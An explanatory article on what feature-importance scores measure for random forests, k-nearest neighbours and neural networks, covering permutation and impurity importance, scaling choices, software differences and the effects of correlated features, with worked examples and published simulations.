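# Ranking the inputs of random forests, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks: what feature-importance scores measure

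## What a feature ranking is, and how the three classifiers use their inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. It uses measured properties of each case, and a feature ranking lists those properties in order of importance. Researchers use rankings to decide which properties to measure and to explain what a trained model does with its inputs.

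Akcura, Poyraz and colleagues (2026), in *Image‐based and biochemical multimodal phenotyping for explainable classification of chia*, ranked 23 properties of chia seeds. They took 1,200 seeds from four genotypes (genetically distinct lines of the plant), trained ten classifiers to tell the lines apart, and scored how much each property contributed. Protein, fibre and ash ranked near the top for several classifiers. A breeder who sees protein ranked first could conclude that the lines differ in protein, that the classifier would do badly without protein measurements, or even that protein content makes one line different from another.

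Those are separate claims, as the protein data show. Akcura and colleagues measured shape and colour seed by seed, but they measured protein once per 100-gram batch and gave the same value to all fifty seeds they scanned from that batch. Each batch held a single genotype, so a protein value could help a classifier just by identifying the batch a seed came from. Protein would rank high whether or not that was why it helped.

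### Features, classes and accuracy

Each of the 23 properties is a feature, meaning one input variable of a classifier, and each of the four genotypes is a class. A learning procedure builds the classifier from the training data, which are cases labelled with their true classes. This is also called fitting the model to the data. Held-out data are further cases with known classes that the procedure never uses. Testing on them matters because a program that merely stored its training cases would label all of them correctly and might still fail on a new one. Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly.

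Akcura and colleagues divided their seeds into ten equal groups, trained each classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating until every group had served as the test set. They repeated this ten times with new divisions. Over those 100 runs, a random forest labelled 86.0% of the held-out seeds correctly on average, a neural network 85.5% and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) 81.3%. Random guessing among four equally common classes would get 25% right.

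An importance score is a number that a procedure assigns to a feature, and a feature ranking sorts the features by their scores. Which kind of score is appropriate depends partly on how the classifier uses its inputs, and random forests, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks use them very differently.

### How each classifier gets from features to a class

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature. For the chia seeds, a small tree might first test whether protein exceeds 26%. It then tests the hue of seeds that pass, labelling them G3 if hue is above 37 degrees and G1 if it is lower. For seeds that fail, it tests carbohydrate to separate G4 from G2. These thresholds are illustrative, though they lie between the class averages in the chia data. The learning procedure builds the tree from the top down, picking the test at each point that leaves the resulting groups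 least mixed.

A random forest combines several hundred such trees, 500 in the chia study, and outputs the class that gets the most votes. If 350 of 500 trees vote for G1, the forest outputs G1, and the share of votes, 0.7, can also serve as a probability. In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) use the share of trees voting for an impending epileptic seizure as a running estimate of the patient's risk.

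The trees in a forest differ because of two sources of randomness, which *Classification of truck-involved crash severity* describes. Each tree has its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original cases, and each test in a tree can choose only from a random subset of the features. With n draws from n cases, the probability that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for large n. So each tree grows without about 37% of the training cases. These are its out-of-bag cases, and they can serve as held-out data for that tree without setting any more cases aside.

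k-NN has hardly any training at all. The program stores the training cases, and for a new case it finds the k stored cases closest to it and outputs the commonest class among them. With k = 7, a seed whose nearest neighbours are five G2 seeds and two G3 seeds gets the label G2. "Closest" usually refers to Euclidean distance: take the difference on each feature, square it, add up the squares and take the root.

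The distance between two seeds depends on the units of measurement. If the seeds differ by 0.18 millimetres in length and 5.8 percentage points in fibre, the squared differences are 0.03 and 33.6, so fibre accounts for 99.9% of the squared distance. If length is recorded in micrometres instead, its difference becomes 180 and the square 32,400, so length accounts for 99.9%. The same seeds may well have different nearest neighbours after the change of units.

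The usual remedy is standardising, which rescales each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Hocke notes that this kind of rescaling ignores the class labels. A useless feature then counts as much in the distance as a useful one. Plain k-NN has no learned weights that could correct for this or show how important each feature is.

A neural network does have learned weights. With one hidden layer, it passes the features through two rounds of weighted sums. For example, a network might have two standardised inputs, protein and hue, and two hidden units, and output the probability that a seed is G1. For a seed with protein 1.0 and hue −0.5, one hidden unit multiplies protein by 0.8 and hue by −0.4 and adds the results to get 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The other uses the weights −0.5 and 0.6 to get −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8. Each unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function,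 for instance one that replaces any negative value with zero, which leaves 1.0 and 0. The network multiplies these by two further weights, say 1.5 and 2.0, and adds the results to get 1.5, which an S-shaped function turns into a probability of 0.82.

Real networks have more units and add a constant to each sum, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. Without the bend, the two rounds would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the hidden layer would add nothing. Training starts from random weights and makes many passes through the data, adjusting all the weights in small steps in the direction that reduces the errors.

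### Three scores and four questions

A common score for random forests is permutation importance, the accuracy a fitted model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. *Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease through Patient Questionnaire and Predictive Modelling* (2018) ranks its features this way. k-NN has no built-in score, as *ML-based validation of experimental randomization in learning games* notes, so researchers either shuffle features for it too or measure the data directly. One direct measure is centroid separation. A class's centroid is the average of its cases on each feature, and a feature's score is the distance between two class centroids along that feature, usually after standardising. A similar measure, a test statistic for the difference between class averages, appears in *Source code for pipeline.feature_importance* from AMPL, a software package for modelling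 chemical compounds. For neural networks, one candidate score is the sum of the absolute weights leaving an input. The Society of Actuaries (2018) suggests examining these weights to gauge importance.

Anyone can compute centroid separation from a table of data without ever running k-NN, whereas the scores for forests and networks need a fitted model. The three numbers can hardly all answer the same question. People who ask which features matter may have any of four in mind:

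1. Association: how far does the feature, taken alone, differ between the classes in the data?
2. Reliance: how far do the predictions or the accuracy of this particular fitted model depend on the feature?
3. Refit loss: how much accuracy disappears when someone removes the feature and trains the model again without it?
4. Causal effect: would changing the feature in the world change the class?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) point out in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that a house's number of rooms and surface area tend to rise together and carry overlapping information about its price, while its neighbourhood may add information the other two lack. Suppose a random forest uses these three features to predict whether a house will sell for more than the city's median price, and consider the number of rooms.

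The number of rooms is strongly associated with price, since expensive houses have more rooms. Reliance depends on the model. If many trees in a forest test the number of rooms, shuffling its values will make the forest less accurate, but another model of the same sales might use surface area almost exclusively and lose almost no accuracy. Refit loss is probably small, because a model retrained without the number of rooms can get most of the same information from surface area. The causal effect is probably small too, because dividing a living room with a wall adds a room but no space, and few buyers will pay extra for that.

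The number of rooms scores better on association than on any other measure. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end shows the opposite pattern. The lamp is on when the two switches are in different positions, so if people leave each switch up or down at random, the position of one switch alone carries no information about the lamp, and its association with the lamp is zero. Yet a model with both switches as inputs can be right every time, removing one reduces its accuracy to chance, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. This pattern is called exclusive-or, or XOR. Slavkov, Petković and colleagues use it in *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* to warn against scoring features one at a time. k-NN would easily predict the lamp from both switches, but centroid separation would still give each switch a score of zero.

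Reliance and refit loss also differ on real data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on 731 days of records to predict daily bicycle rentals (a number rather than a class, but the same reasoning applies). They ranked the 12 features twice, once by shuffling and once by refitting. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order. The forest predicted well, so a bad model probably doesn't explain the difference. Shuffling leaves the forest unchanged, whereas refitting lets the learning procedure compensate for the missing feature. Accordingly, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learner, the procedure that produces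 such models.

Causal effect is the hardest of the four to infer from a ranking. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, although wetting the ground does not cause rain. A feature can also affect the outcome and still score zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, construct a chain in which one variable affects the outcome only through another. For example, if rain raises a river that then floods a road, a model that already has the river level may gain nothing from the rainfall figure. The refit loss of rainfall is then zero, even though the rain caused the flood. Raskutti and colleagues also prove that an experiment can solve part of this problem. When an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature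 is associated with the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it.

Whether to measure association, refit loss or reliance depends on the decision to be made. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with a panel of blood markers may want to know which markers go with the disease, which is a question of association. The same doctor may ask whether a marker is necessary for the best possible prediction, and refit loss answers that. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. The value of a feature on its own is useful for screening or for judging a cheap measurement, and its value beyond the other features is useful for deciding whether to collect it at all. Someone auditing a model that a hospital already uses needs reliance, because the audit concerns that particular model.

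### Whole models and single predictions

Permutation importance, centroid separation and summed absolute weights each give a feature one number for the whole model or data set. But someone whose loan application a bank has rejected wants the reasons for that one decision. Researchers call explanations of the whole model global and explanations of one prediction local. One local method that Molnar and colleagues list is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome.

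The small chia tree shows why one kind of ranking cannot replace the other. A seed with 24% protein fails the first test and goes on to the carbohydrate test, so its hue does not affect its label. Hue would still appear in the global ranking, because it determines the label of every seed on the other branch. A rarely used feature can get a low global score. If a tree tests a feature at only one point, and one case in fifty reaches that point, then shuffling the feature can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if it alone determines the label in those cases.

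*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) classifies scores both by whether they are global or local and by whether they explain the model or the data. A scientist who wants to learn about the world from the data may need a different global score from an engineer who wants to know what a program does.

### The missing definition

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of importance. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests and the shuffling score in 2001, tied importance to prediction, but according to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) he never worked towards a "satisfactory theoretical definition". Slavkov and colleagues observe that every ranking algorithm has its own implicit definition.

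Reyero Lobo and colleagues call feature importance "inherently subjective" and propose only a minimum requirement, that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Centroid separation cannot meet that requirement because its calculation leaves out the other features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen are more permissive. They write that under a definition that shares credit among overlapping features, giving some credit to a mere proxy "is not an error". Each position seems reasonable in a different situation. A clinic choosing one of two overlapping blood tests would want both to score well, while a clinic that already runs one would want the other to score near zero.

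Applied researchers tend to use whichever score suits the classifier they are working with. Acharya and colleagues shuffled features for k-NN, used the size of the coefficients for linear models, and used Gini importance for the forest. Gini importance adds up how much the tests on a feature reduce the mixing of classes inside the trees. Akcura and colleagues also used Gini importance for their forest, but shuffled features for both k-NN and the neural network.

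## Random forests: computing the accuracy lost when a feature is shuffled

Permutation importance measures how much a trained forest relies on a feature. Shuffling the feature gives each case another case's value, whereas deleting it would leave the trees that test it without a value to test. In the chia data, shuffling would preserve the average and range of the protein values, but a seed's protein value would no longer be related to its genotype.

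### The procedure

In the usual version, each tree faces its own out-of-bag cases, the ones left out of its training set. For protein in the chia forest, the steps are:

1. Pass the tree's out-of-bag seeds down the tree and note the share that it labels correctly.
2. Shuffle the protein values among those seeds, leaving their other features and their true classes alone.
3. Pass the altered seeds down the same tree and note the share again.
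4. Subtract the share after shuffling from the share before.
5. Do the same for every tree in the forest and average the differences.

To score the next feature, restore the true protein values and start again with, say, hue.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests*, write this as a formula. Suppose tree t has n out-of-bag cases and labels c of them correctly before someone shuffles feature j, and c′ of them afterwards. Then

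loss of tree t for feature j = c/n − c′/n

and the importance of feature j is the average of these losses over all the trees.

For example, a forest might have three trees with 40 out-of-bag seeds each. One tree labels 36 seeds correctly before protein is shuffled and 24 afterwards, so its accuracy falls by 0.3. Another goes from 34 to 30, a loss of 0.1. The last tree never uses protein, so shuffling cannot change its labels and its loss is exactly 0. Shuffling protein therefore lowers accuracy by an average of 0.133 per tree, or about 13 percentage points.

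Scores can be slightly negative. If a tree classifies 30 of 40 seeds correctly before a useless feature is shuffled and 31 afterwards, its loss is −0.025. Such chance gains and losses mostly cancel out over hundreds of trees.

The score averages the lost accuracy over all trees, including those that don't use the feature. If shuffling a feature lowers accuracy by 0.2 in one tree out of ten and has no effect in the others, the feature gets a score of 0.02, the same as one whose shuffling lowers accuracy by 0.02 in every tree. A useful feature can be missing from many trees because each test chooses from a random subset of the features. MathWorks' *oobPermutedPredictorImportance*, the manual page for a MATLAB function, therefore advises users who want importance scores from data with many features to let every test choose from all of them. But this makes the trees more alike, and much of a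 forest's accuracy comes from differences between its trees, so a forest grown for importance scores may not be the one to use for prediction.

The procedure is cheap, since nobody has to train anything twice. Computing refit loss for the 23 chia features would take 23 more forests.

The same method can also score a feature's importance for a single case. The lecture slides *Random Forests for Regression and Classification* describe comparing the share of trees that misclassify the case before and after the feature is shuffled, using only the trees for which the case is out-of-bag. In the slides' example, 10% of these trees misclassify a case before any shuffling. Shuffling one feature raises this to 11%, and shuffling another raises it to 35%, so the forest's prediction for that case depends hardly at all on the first feature and heavily on the second.

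### Raw and scaled scores

The 0.133 in the example is a raw score. Some programs divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between forests of that size. The standard error is the standard deviation of the trees' losses divided by the square root of the number of trees. For losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.153, the standard error is 0.153/√3 = 0.088, and the scaled score is 0.133/0.088, or about 1.5.

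If the forest has 300 trees, of which 100 lose 0.3, 100 lose 0.1 and 100 lose nothing, the raw score is still 0.133. The standard deviation is 0.125, close to its earlier value, but dividing it by the square root of 300, which is 17.3, gives a standard error of only 0.0072. The scaled score is therefore about 18.5, twelve times what it was, even though the trees rely on protein exactly as much as before.

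Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, found the same thing in simulations. They generated data sets of 100, 200 or 500 cases with five features, only one of which was related to the class, and grew forests of 100, 200 or 500 trees. They repeated each combination 1,000 times. The relevant feature's raw score rose with the strength of its relation to the class and with the number of cases, and did not depend on the number of trees. Its scaled score rose with the number of trees, which the researcher chooses, but oddly fell as the number of cases grew.

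Within one forest, the standard deviation can change the ranking, but the number of trees cannot, because it is the same for every feature. Suppose shuffling hue lowers the three trees' accuracy by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04. Its raw score of 0.05 is well below protein's 0.133, but its scaled score is 8.7 against protein's 1.5. Hue now ranks first because shuffling it lowers every tree's accuracy by a similar small amount, while shuffling protein greatly lowers the accuracy of some trees and does not affect others.

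Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, call scaling questionable for a related reason. (MDA stands for mean decrease accuracy, another name for permutation importance.) A feature with almost no influence has losses all close to zero, so their standard deviation is also close to zero, and dividing by it may produce a large score. Strobl and colleagues also prefer the raw score. Large scores are easy to identify as scaled, because a raw score is a loss of accuracy and cannot exceed 1, or 100 percentage points.

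### Breiman's experiments

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proposed the shuffling score with two demonstrations. His version differed a little from the one above. He shuffled the feature, had all the trees for which a case was out-of-bag vote on its class, and reported the percentage by which the error rose. By this measure, an increase in error from 4% to 12% is a 200% rise and an increase from 40% to 48% is a 20% rise, although both forests lose eight points of accuracy. Reporting the error this way does not change the ranking of features within one forest, but it makes scores from different data sets hard to compare.

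Breiman trained a forest of 1,000 trees to classify 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error, a far larger increase than for any other issue. A new forest trained on issue 4 alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes, so the feature with the highest score was sufficient by itself. Breiman did not report training a forest on the other 15 votes, so we don't know whether issue 4 was also necessary.

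The diabetes data gave a less tidy result. They held 768 cases and eight features, and variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. Breiman again trained new forests on selected features, 100 times each, with a random tenth of the cases held out:

| Features used | Error on held-out cases |
|---|---|
| All eight | 23.1% |
| Variable 2 | 29.7% |
| Variables 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
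| Variables 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

Variable 8 ranked second, yet adding it to variable 2 gained only 0.3 points. Adding variable 6, which ranked third, gained 3.3 points and closed half the gap to the full forest. Breiman mistakenly writes that variable 6 "is no help once variable 2 is entered", which contradicts his own figures. He ends the same paragraph by correctly naming variable 8 as the one that overlaps with variable 2.

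He explains this by imagining two identical features. The trees use each about equally often, so shuffling either one reduces accuracy equally and both get high scores, even though a new forest would be just as accurate with only one of them. Ranking features by shuffling is therefore a poor way to choose the best pair. Correlated features cause further problems.

*Random Forests for Regression and Classification* reports a different kind of test, which added columns of pure noise to 13 standard data sets and counted how many real features stayed at the top of the forest's importance ranking. All nine real features of a breast cancer data set stayed on top with 100 noise features, and even with 10,000. With 100 noise features, only about three of the six real features in a set of liver data stayed on top, and about ten of 24 in German credit data. The noise also raised the liver forest's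 error from 25.7% to 40.8%. But a forest can lose accuracy and still rank features well. On a set of vowel sounds, the error rose from 2.6% to 17.9%, yet all ten real features still ranked above the noise. Ranking a real feature below the noise is not necessarily a mistake, since some measured properties are useless for prediction.

### Accuracy, margin or area under the curve

Breiman first measured the effect of shuffling a feature by counting wrong labels, but he soon gave this up. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, he and Adele Cutler wrote in 2003 that the count is too volatile when there are many features. They recommended using the margin instead, which is the probability the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class.

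Suppose 60% of the trees vote for a seed's true genotype and 40% for another, a margin of 0.2. If shuffling hue changes the votes to 52% and 48%, the margin falls to 0.04, but the label is still correct, so the forest's accuracy does not change. When hundreds of features each contribute a little, shuffling one may reduce margins in this way and have almost no other effect. Counting wrong labels would then detect the effect only in the few cases that were already close to a tie.

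Accuracy has another weakness when one class is rare. A model that diagnoses a disease from a single blood marker is 100% accurate if the marker is positive in everyone with the disease and negative in everyone else. If half the people tested have the disease, shuffling the marker reduces accuracy to 50%. If only one in a hundred has it, most people are healthy and receive another healthy person's negative value, so the model still labels them correctly. Accuracy after shuffling is then 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. The marker identifies the disease equally well in both cases, but its importance score is 0.5 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

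The area under the ROC curve avoids this. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Shuffling the perfect marker lowers the area from 1 to 0.5 however rare the disease is. The area also helps when a forest never labels anyone as sick because the votes for disease never reach a majority. Shuffling a feature may then leave every label unchanged, so every feature scores zero on accuracy, even though the share of votes for disease separates high-risk from low-risk patients quite well.

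scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual of a widely used Python library, warns that different error measures can give significantly different importances when the classes are unbalanced. Most software leaves the choice to the user, if only through an add-on. For forests grown with the R package ranger, for example, the function that R Documentation's *varImpRanger* describes recomputes the scores with any of a long list of measures.

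### What the software packages do

The analyst also has to decide whether to compute the error tree by tree or for the forest as a whole, and which cases to shuffle.

Shuffling a feature can make individual trees less accurate without changing the forest's prediction. One case in the slides is out-of-bag for 339 trees, of which 283 vote for class 1 and 56 for class 2. If class 1 is correct and shuffling a feature turns 60 correct votes into wrong ones, the share of trees that classify the case correctly falls from 83% to 66%. The forest still votes for class 1 by 223 to 116, so its accuracy on this case doesn't change. Tree-by-tree scores therefore describe the typical tree rather than the whole forest, which is the classifier people actually use.

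Out-of-bag and held-out cases test what the forest has learned about new data, but training cases do not. Trees in a forest usually grow until they fit their training cases almost perfectly, and some of their tests use features that are pure noise. Shuffling a noise feature then sends training cases down the wrong branches and lowers accuracy, so the feature seems important even though it doesn't help predict new cases. scikit-learn's manual suggests comparing importance on training and held-out cases, because features that matter only on the training cases may be causing the model to overfit, or fit accidents of its training data.

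Bénard and colleagues read the source code of four popular packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions of permutation importance in use. The first four rows of this table follow their account and the packages' manuals, and the last two follow the makers' documentation:

| Software | Error computed for | Cases shuffled | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
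| randomForest (R) | each tree | out-of-bag | scaled loss, unless switched off |
| ranger (R) | each tree | out-of-bag | raw loss, on request |
| randomForestSRC (R) | each tree or whole forest | out-of-bag or separate test cases | depends on the options |
| scikit-learn (Python) | whole model | any the user supplies | raw loss, averaged over repeated shuffles |
| permutationImportance (MATLAB) | whole model | training cases by default | loss averaged over ten shuffles |
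| Minitab | whole forest | out-of-bag | based on the margin |

So two R users can shuffle the same features of the same data and get different rankings, because randomForest scales by default and R Documentation's *Ranger* lists scaling as an option that is off by default. R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure*, the manual page for randomForest, confusingly calls the divisor both "standard errors" and a standard deviation. For the three trees above, dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.87 rather than 1.5.

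The function that MathWorks added to MATLAB in 2024 uses training cases by default, while the older MATLAB function uses out-of-bag cases. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* gives the margin in terms of votes, as in the hue example.

Bénard and colleagues recommend using out-of-bag cases rather than a separate test set for forests, because setting cases aside leaves fewer to train on and makes the forest worse. This is good advice for studies of forests alone, but k-NN and neural networks have no out-of-bag cases, so a study that shuffles features for all three classifiers needs a common held-out set.

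Anyone reporting permutation importance should state which of these versions they used, regardless of the package. scikit-learn's manual recommends checking the model's accuracy on held-out data before looking at importance scores, since a feature that is unimportant to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

### What the score estimates in a simple case

Accuracy is hard to analyse because a small change in the votes either flips the predicted label or leaves it unchanged. A model that predicts a number is much easier to analyse when its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a linear model, the importance score then has an exact formula.

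Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as a constant, plus b times its area, plus terms for the other features, and that least squares (the method that minimises the average squared error) has set the coefficients. Let e be the model's error for one house. Shuffling replaces the area a of that house with the area a′ of another. The prediction moves by b(a′ − a), so the new error is e + b(a − a′), and its square is

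e² + 2eb(a − a′) + b²(a − a′)².

Now average over all the houses and all possible shuffles. The e² term is the error the model had before, which the score subtracts. The middle term averages to zero on the training data, because least squares always leaves errors that have mean zero and no correlation with area, and the shuffled areas have no connection with the errors either. In the last term, the average squared difference between two randomly paired areas is twice the variance of area, where the variance is the standard deviation squared. This leaves

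importance of area = 2 × b² × variance of area.

A feature with a coefficient of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 2 × 9 × 4 = 72. One with a coefficient of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 50, because it varies less from house to house. The score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the price, since the coefficient is squared. It also doesn't depend on the feature's units. Recording area in square centimetres instead of square metres makes the coefficient 10,000 times smaller and the standard deviation 10,000 times larger, so their product stays the same.

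The factor of two arises because the model uses the shuffled values as if they were correct. Replacing every area with the average would raise the squared error by b² times the variance, half as much, so a shuffled feature is worse than a missing one. An example in scikit-learn's manual shows this effect. A nearly least-squares linear model predicts a numerical outcome from a different set of diabetes data, with an R² of 0.356 on held-out cases, meaning that it accounts for about 36% of the variance in the outcome. Its four leading features have scores of 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056. These add up to 0.524, more than the model's entire R², so permutation scores are not shares of a total.

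Bénard and colleagues proved what value each forest version of the score approaches as the number of cases grows. Their result covers numerical outcomes and squared error, under conditions that let the forest learn the true relationship. When the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, the tree-by-tree score and the score from a separate test set both approach twice the variance of the feature's own effect. For a linear effect, this is the formula above. The whole-forest score on out-of-bag cases approaches half as much, because each tree shuffles the feature independently. Averaging the trees therefore in effect averages each case's prediction over many shuffled values, which is close to replacing the feature with its mean. The test-set version also scores the whole forest, but it applies the same shuffle to all the trees, so its limit is still twice the variance.

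If the features are independent, the halved quantity is also the explained variance that a model loses when retrained without the feature. Reliance and refit loss then give the same ranking, at least with enough data.

The agreement no longer holds when features are correlated and also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The versions then approach quantities that differ by more than a constant factor and can rank the same features differently. Even without interactions, the versions can give different results on a finite data set. In one of Bénard and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 cases and 200 features in correlated groups, the whole-forest version put the five relevant features in the top five places in 33% of runs, while the tree-by-tree version used in randomForest and ranger did so in none.

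### Impurity importance

Forests offer a second score that involves no shuffling. Impurity importance, also called Gini importance or mean decrease impurity, measures how much the tests on a feature reduce the Gini index as the trees grow. The Gini index of a group is the probability that two cases drawn from it at random, with replacement, belong to different classes. For 100 seeds divided equally between two genotypes, G1 and G2, it is 0.5. If a test on protein splits them into one group with 40 seeds of G1 and 10 of G2, and another with 10 of G1 and 40 of G2, the index in each group is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, a reduction of 0.18. The same reduction from a test further down the tree, which only a fifth of the seeds reach, counts for a fifth as much. A feature's score is the sum of its weighted reductions in each tree, averaged over the trees.

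The program has already computed these reductions to choose its tests, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and many studies report it for that reason. *Random Forests for Regression and Classification* calls it a "rough-and-ready measure".

In the example of the staircase lamp with two switches, a tree that tests switch A first gains nothing from that test, because the lamp is on half the time whichever way A points. It then tests switch B on both branches and gets every case right. B therefore gets all the credit, 0.5, although B alone is as useless as A. In a forest, about half the trees will start with B instead, so each switch averages about 0.25. Shuffling, by contrast, gives each switch 0.5 in either kind of tree, because the tree can only guess unless it has the correct positions of both.

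The lamp example also shows that impurity importance, unlike permutation importance, divides up a fixed total. In a tree that separates its training cases completely, the features' credits always add up to the impurity at the root, so one feature can gain credit only if another loses it.

The more serious difference is that impurity importance uses the training cases, so a test that separates a few of them by accident adds to a feature's score like any other test. scikit-learn's manual warns that an overfitted forest can give high impurity scores to features that are useless on new data, and the scores of features with many distinct values are inflated most. Bénard and colleagues cite a proof by Scornet that the score approaches a meaningful quantity if the features are independent and their effects add up, and they describe the score as ill-defined otherwise.

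The chia study scored features by impurity for the random forest but by shuffling for k-NN and the neural network, so when protein ranks higher in one list than in another, the difference may come from the scoring method rather than the classifier.

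## Random forests: what shuffling measures when features are correlated

Breiman explained his diabetes result by imagining two identical features. The formula for linear models gives the effect of shuffling one of them. Suppose columns A and B are identical, each with variance 1, and the outcome equals their shared value. A model that predicts the average of A and B is always right. Each column has a coefficient of 0.5, so shuffling one adds 2 × 0.5² × 1 = 0.5 to the squared error. A model that uses only A is also always right, but shuffling A adds 2 to the squared error.

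Shuffling both columns together, so that each case receives both values from the same other case, adds 2 to the error whichever model is used. For the averaging model, that is twice the sum of the scores from shuffling each column separately.

Two other methods give A a score of zero. Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among cases that are alike on the other features. Cases with the same value of B also have the same value of A, so exchanging their A values changes nothing. Refit loss is zero because a model retrained without A can use B.

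| Model | Shuffle A | Shuffle B | Shuffle both together | Conditional permutation or refit loss, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 × A − 2 × B | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The three models make identical predictions for every real case, so they have the same accuracy on any real test data. Their permutation scores range from 0 to 18 because shuffling one column creates mismatches between values that always agree in real data.

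With more copies, the scores fall further. A model that averages ten copies of x has a coefficient of 0.1 for each, so each scores 0.02. An unrelated feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.2 would score 0.08 and rank above all ten, although together they score 2. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) warns that shuffling one of two nearly identical features may do little damage if the model can get similar information from the other. However, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) points out that when a model uses both features, the loss from shuffling one need not fall to zero as their correlation approaches 1.

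### Why correlated features can also score too high

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns of a different problem, which is that shuffling one feature can create impossible records. In its telescope data, a density is calculated from size, width and length, so shuffling size alone makes the four numbers contradict each other. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a simpler example. If a model's features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate, or predict where it had no training data, and its errors there count towards the importance score.

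Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, show how this happens in a forest. They generated 200 cases with two features, x₁ and x₂, which ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect. Some trees still test x₂ because it is a good stand-in for x₁. Suppose a case has high values of both features and shuffling gives it a low x₂. Hardly any training cases have similar values. A tree that uses x₁ to separate high outcomes from low ones still predicts a high outcome, but one that uses x₂ puts the case in a group with low outcomes. The forest's average prediction therefore falls, and x₂ gets a positive score despite having no effect. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the forest's predictions followed x₁ correctly where there were data and responded to both features elsewhere.

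Neural networks have no such groups of training cases, but predictions varied much more between networks trained on different samples of the same kind in regions without training data than in regions with it. This variation also adds to the error after shuffling.

A feature that is merely correlated with a true predictor can get into a forest because the learning procedure chooses a tree's first test by judging each feature on its own. Judged this way, the correlated feature can score almost as well as the predictor. Further down the tree, earlier tests have already used some of the information the two features share, so the correlated feature adds less.

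Dilution and inflation can occur in the same pair of features. A stand-in with no effect of its own can only gain score, while the feature it stands in for may lose some. Dilution dominates when several near-copies share a single effect, because each new copy makes the model depend less on the others. Inflation dominates when correlated features each have an effect in the same direction, because the group then has a strong joint relation to the outcome and the procedure uses its members often. Two simulations show that inflation is also worse when the data set is small or each test has few candidate features.

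### Two simulations with known answers

Strobl and colleagues generated data with twelve features, each with variance 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the other eight were independent. The last column of this table, which follows from that design, gives each feature's covariance with the outcome. This measures how strongly the two are related without accounting for the other features.

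| Features | Coefficient | In the correlated group? | Covariance with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | yes | 11.3 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | 10.8 |
| 5 and 6 | −5 | no | −5 |
| 7 | −2 | no | −2 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 | no | 0 |

Feature 4 has no effect on the outcome, and feature 5 has a large one. Yet when each is considered alone, feature 4 is more than twice as strongly related to the outcome as feature 5.

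Strobl and colleagues grew forests with one, three or eight candidate features for each test, and repeated the experiment 500 times. With three or eight candidates, the procedure picked features 3 and 4 for the first test of a tree less often than features 1 and 2, but more often than features 5 and 6. Across all the tests in a tree, features 3 and 4 lost most of this advantage, though they still appeared more often than features 7 and 8, whose coefficients match theirs in size.

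Plain shuffling scored the correlated features much higher than their coefficients warranted. The bias was worst with one candidate feature per test, because a feature was then never compared with the correlated feature it stood in for. Allowing eight candidates reduced the bias but made the scores vary more from run to run. Under conditional permutation, features 1 and 2 scored about the same as features 5 and 6, consistent with their coefficients. The scores of features 3 and 4 fell considerably but stayed above those of 7 and 8.

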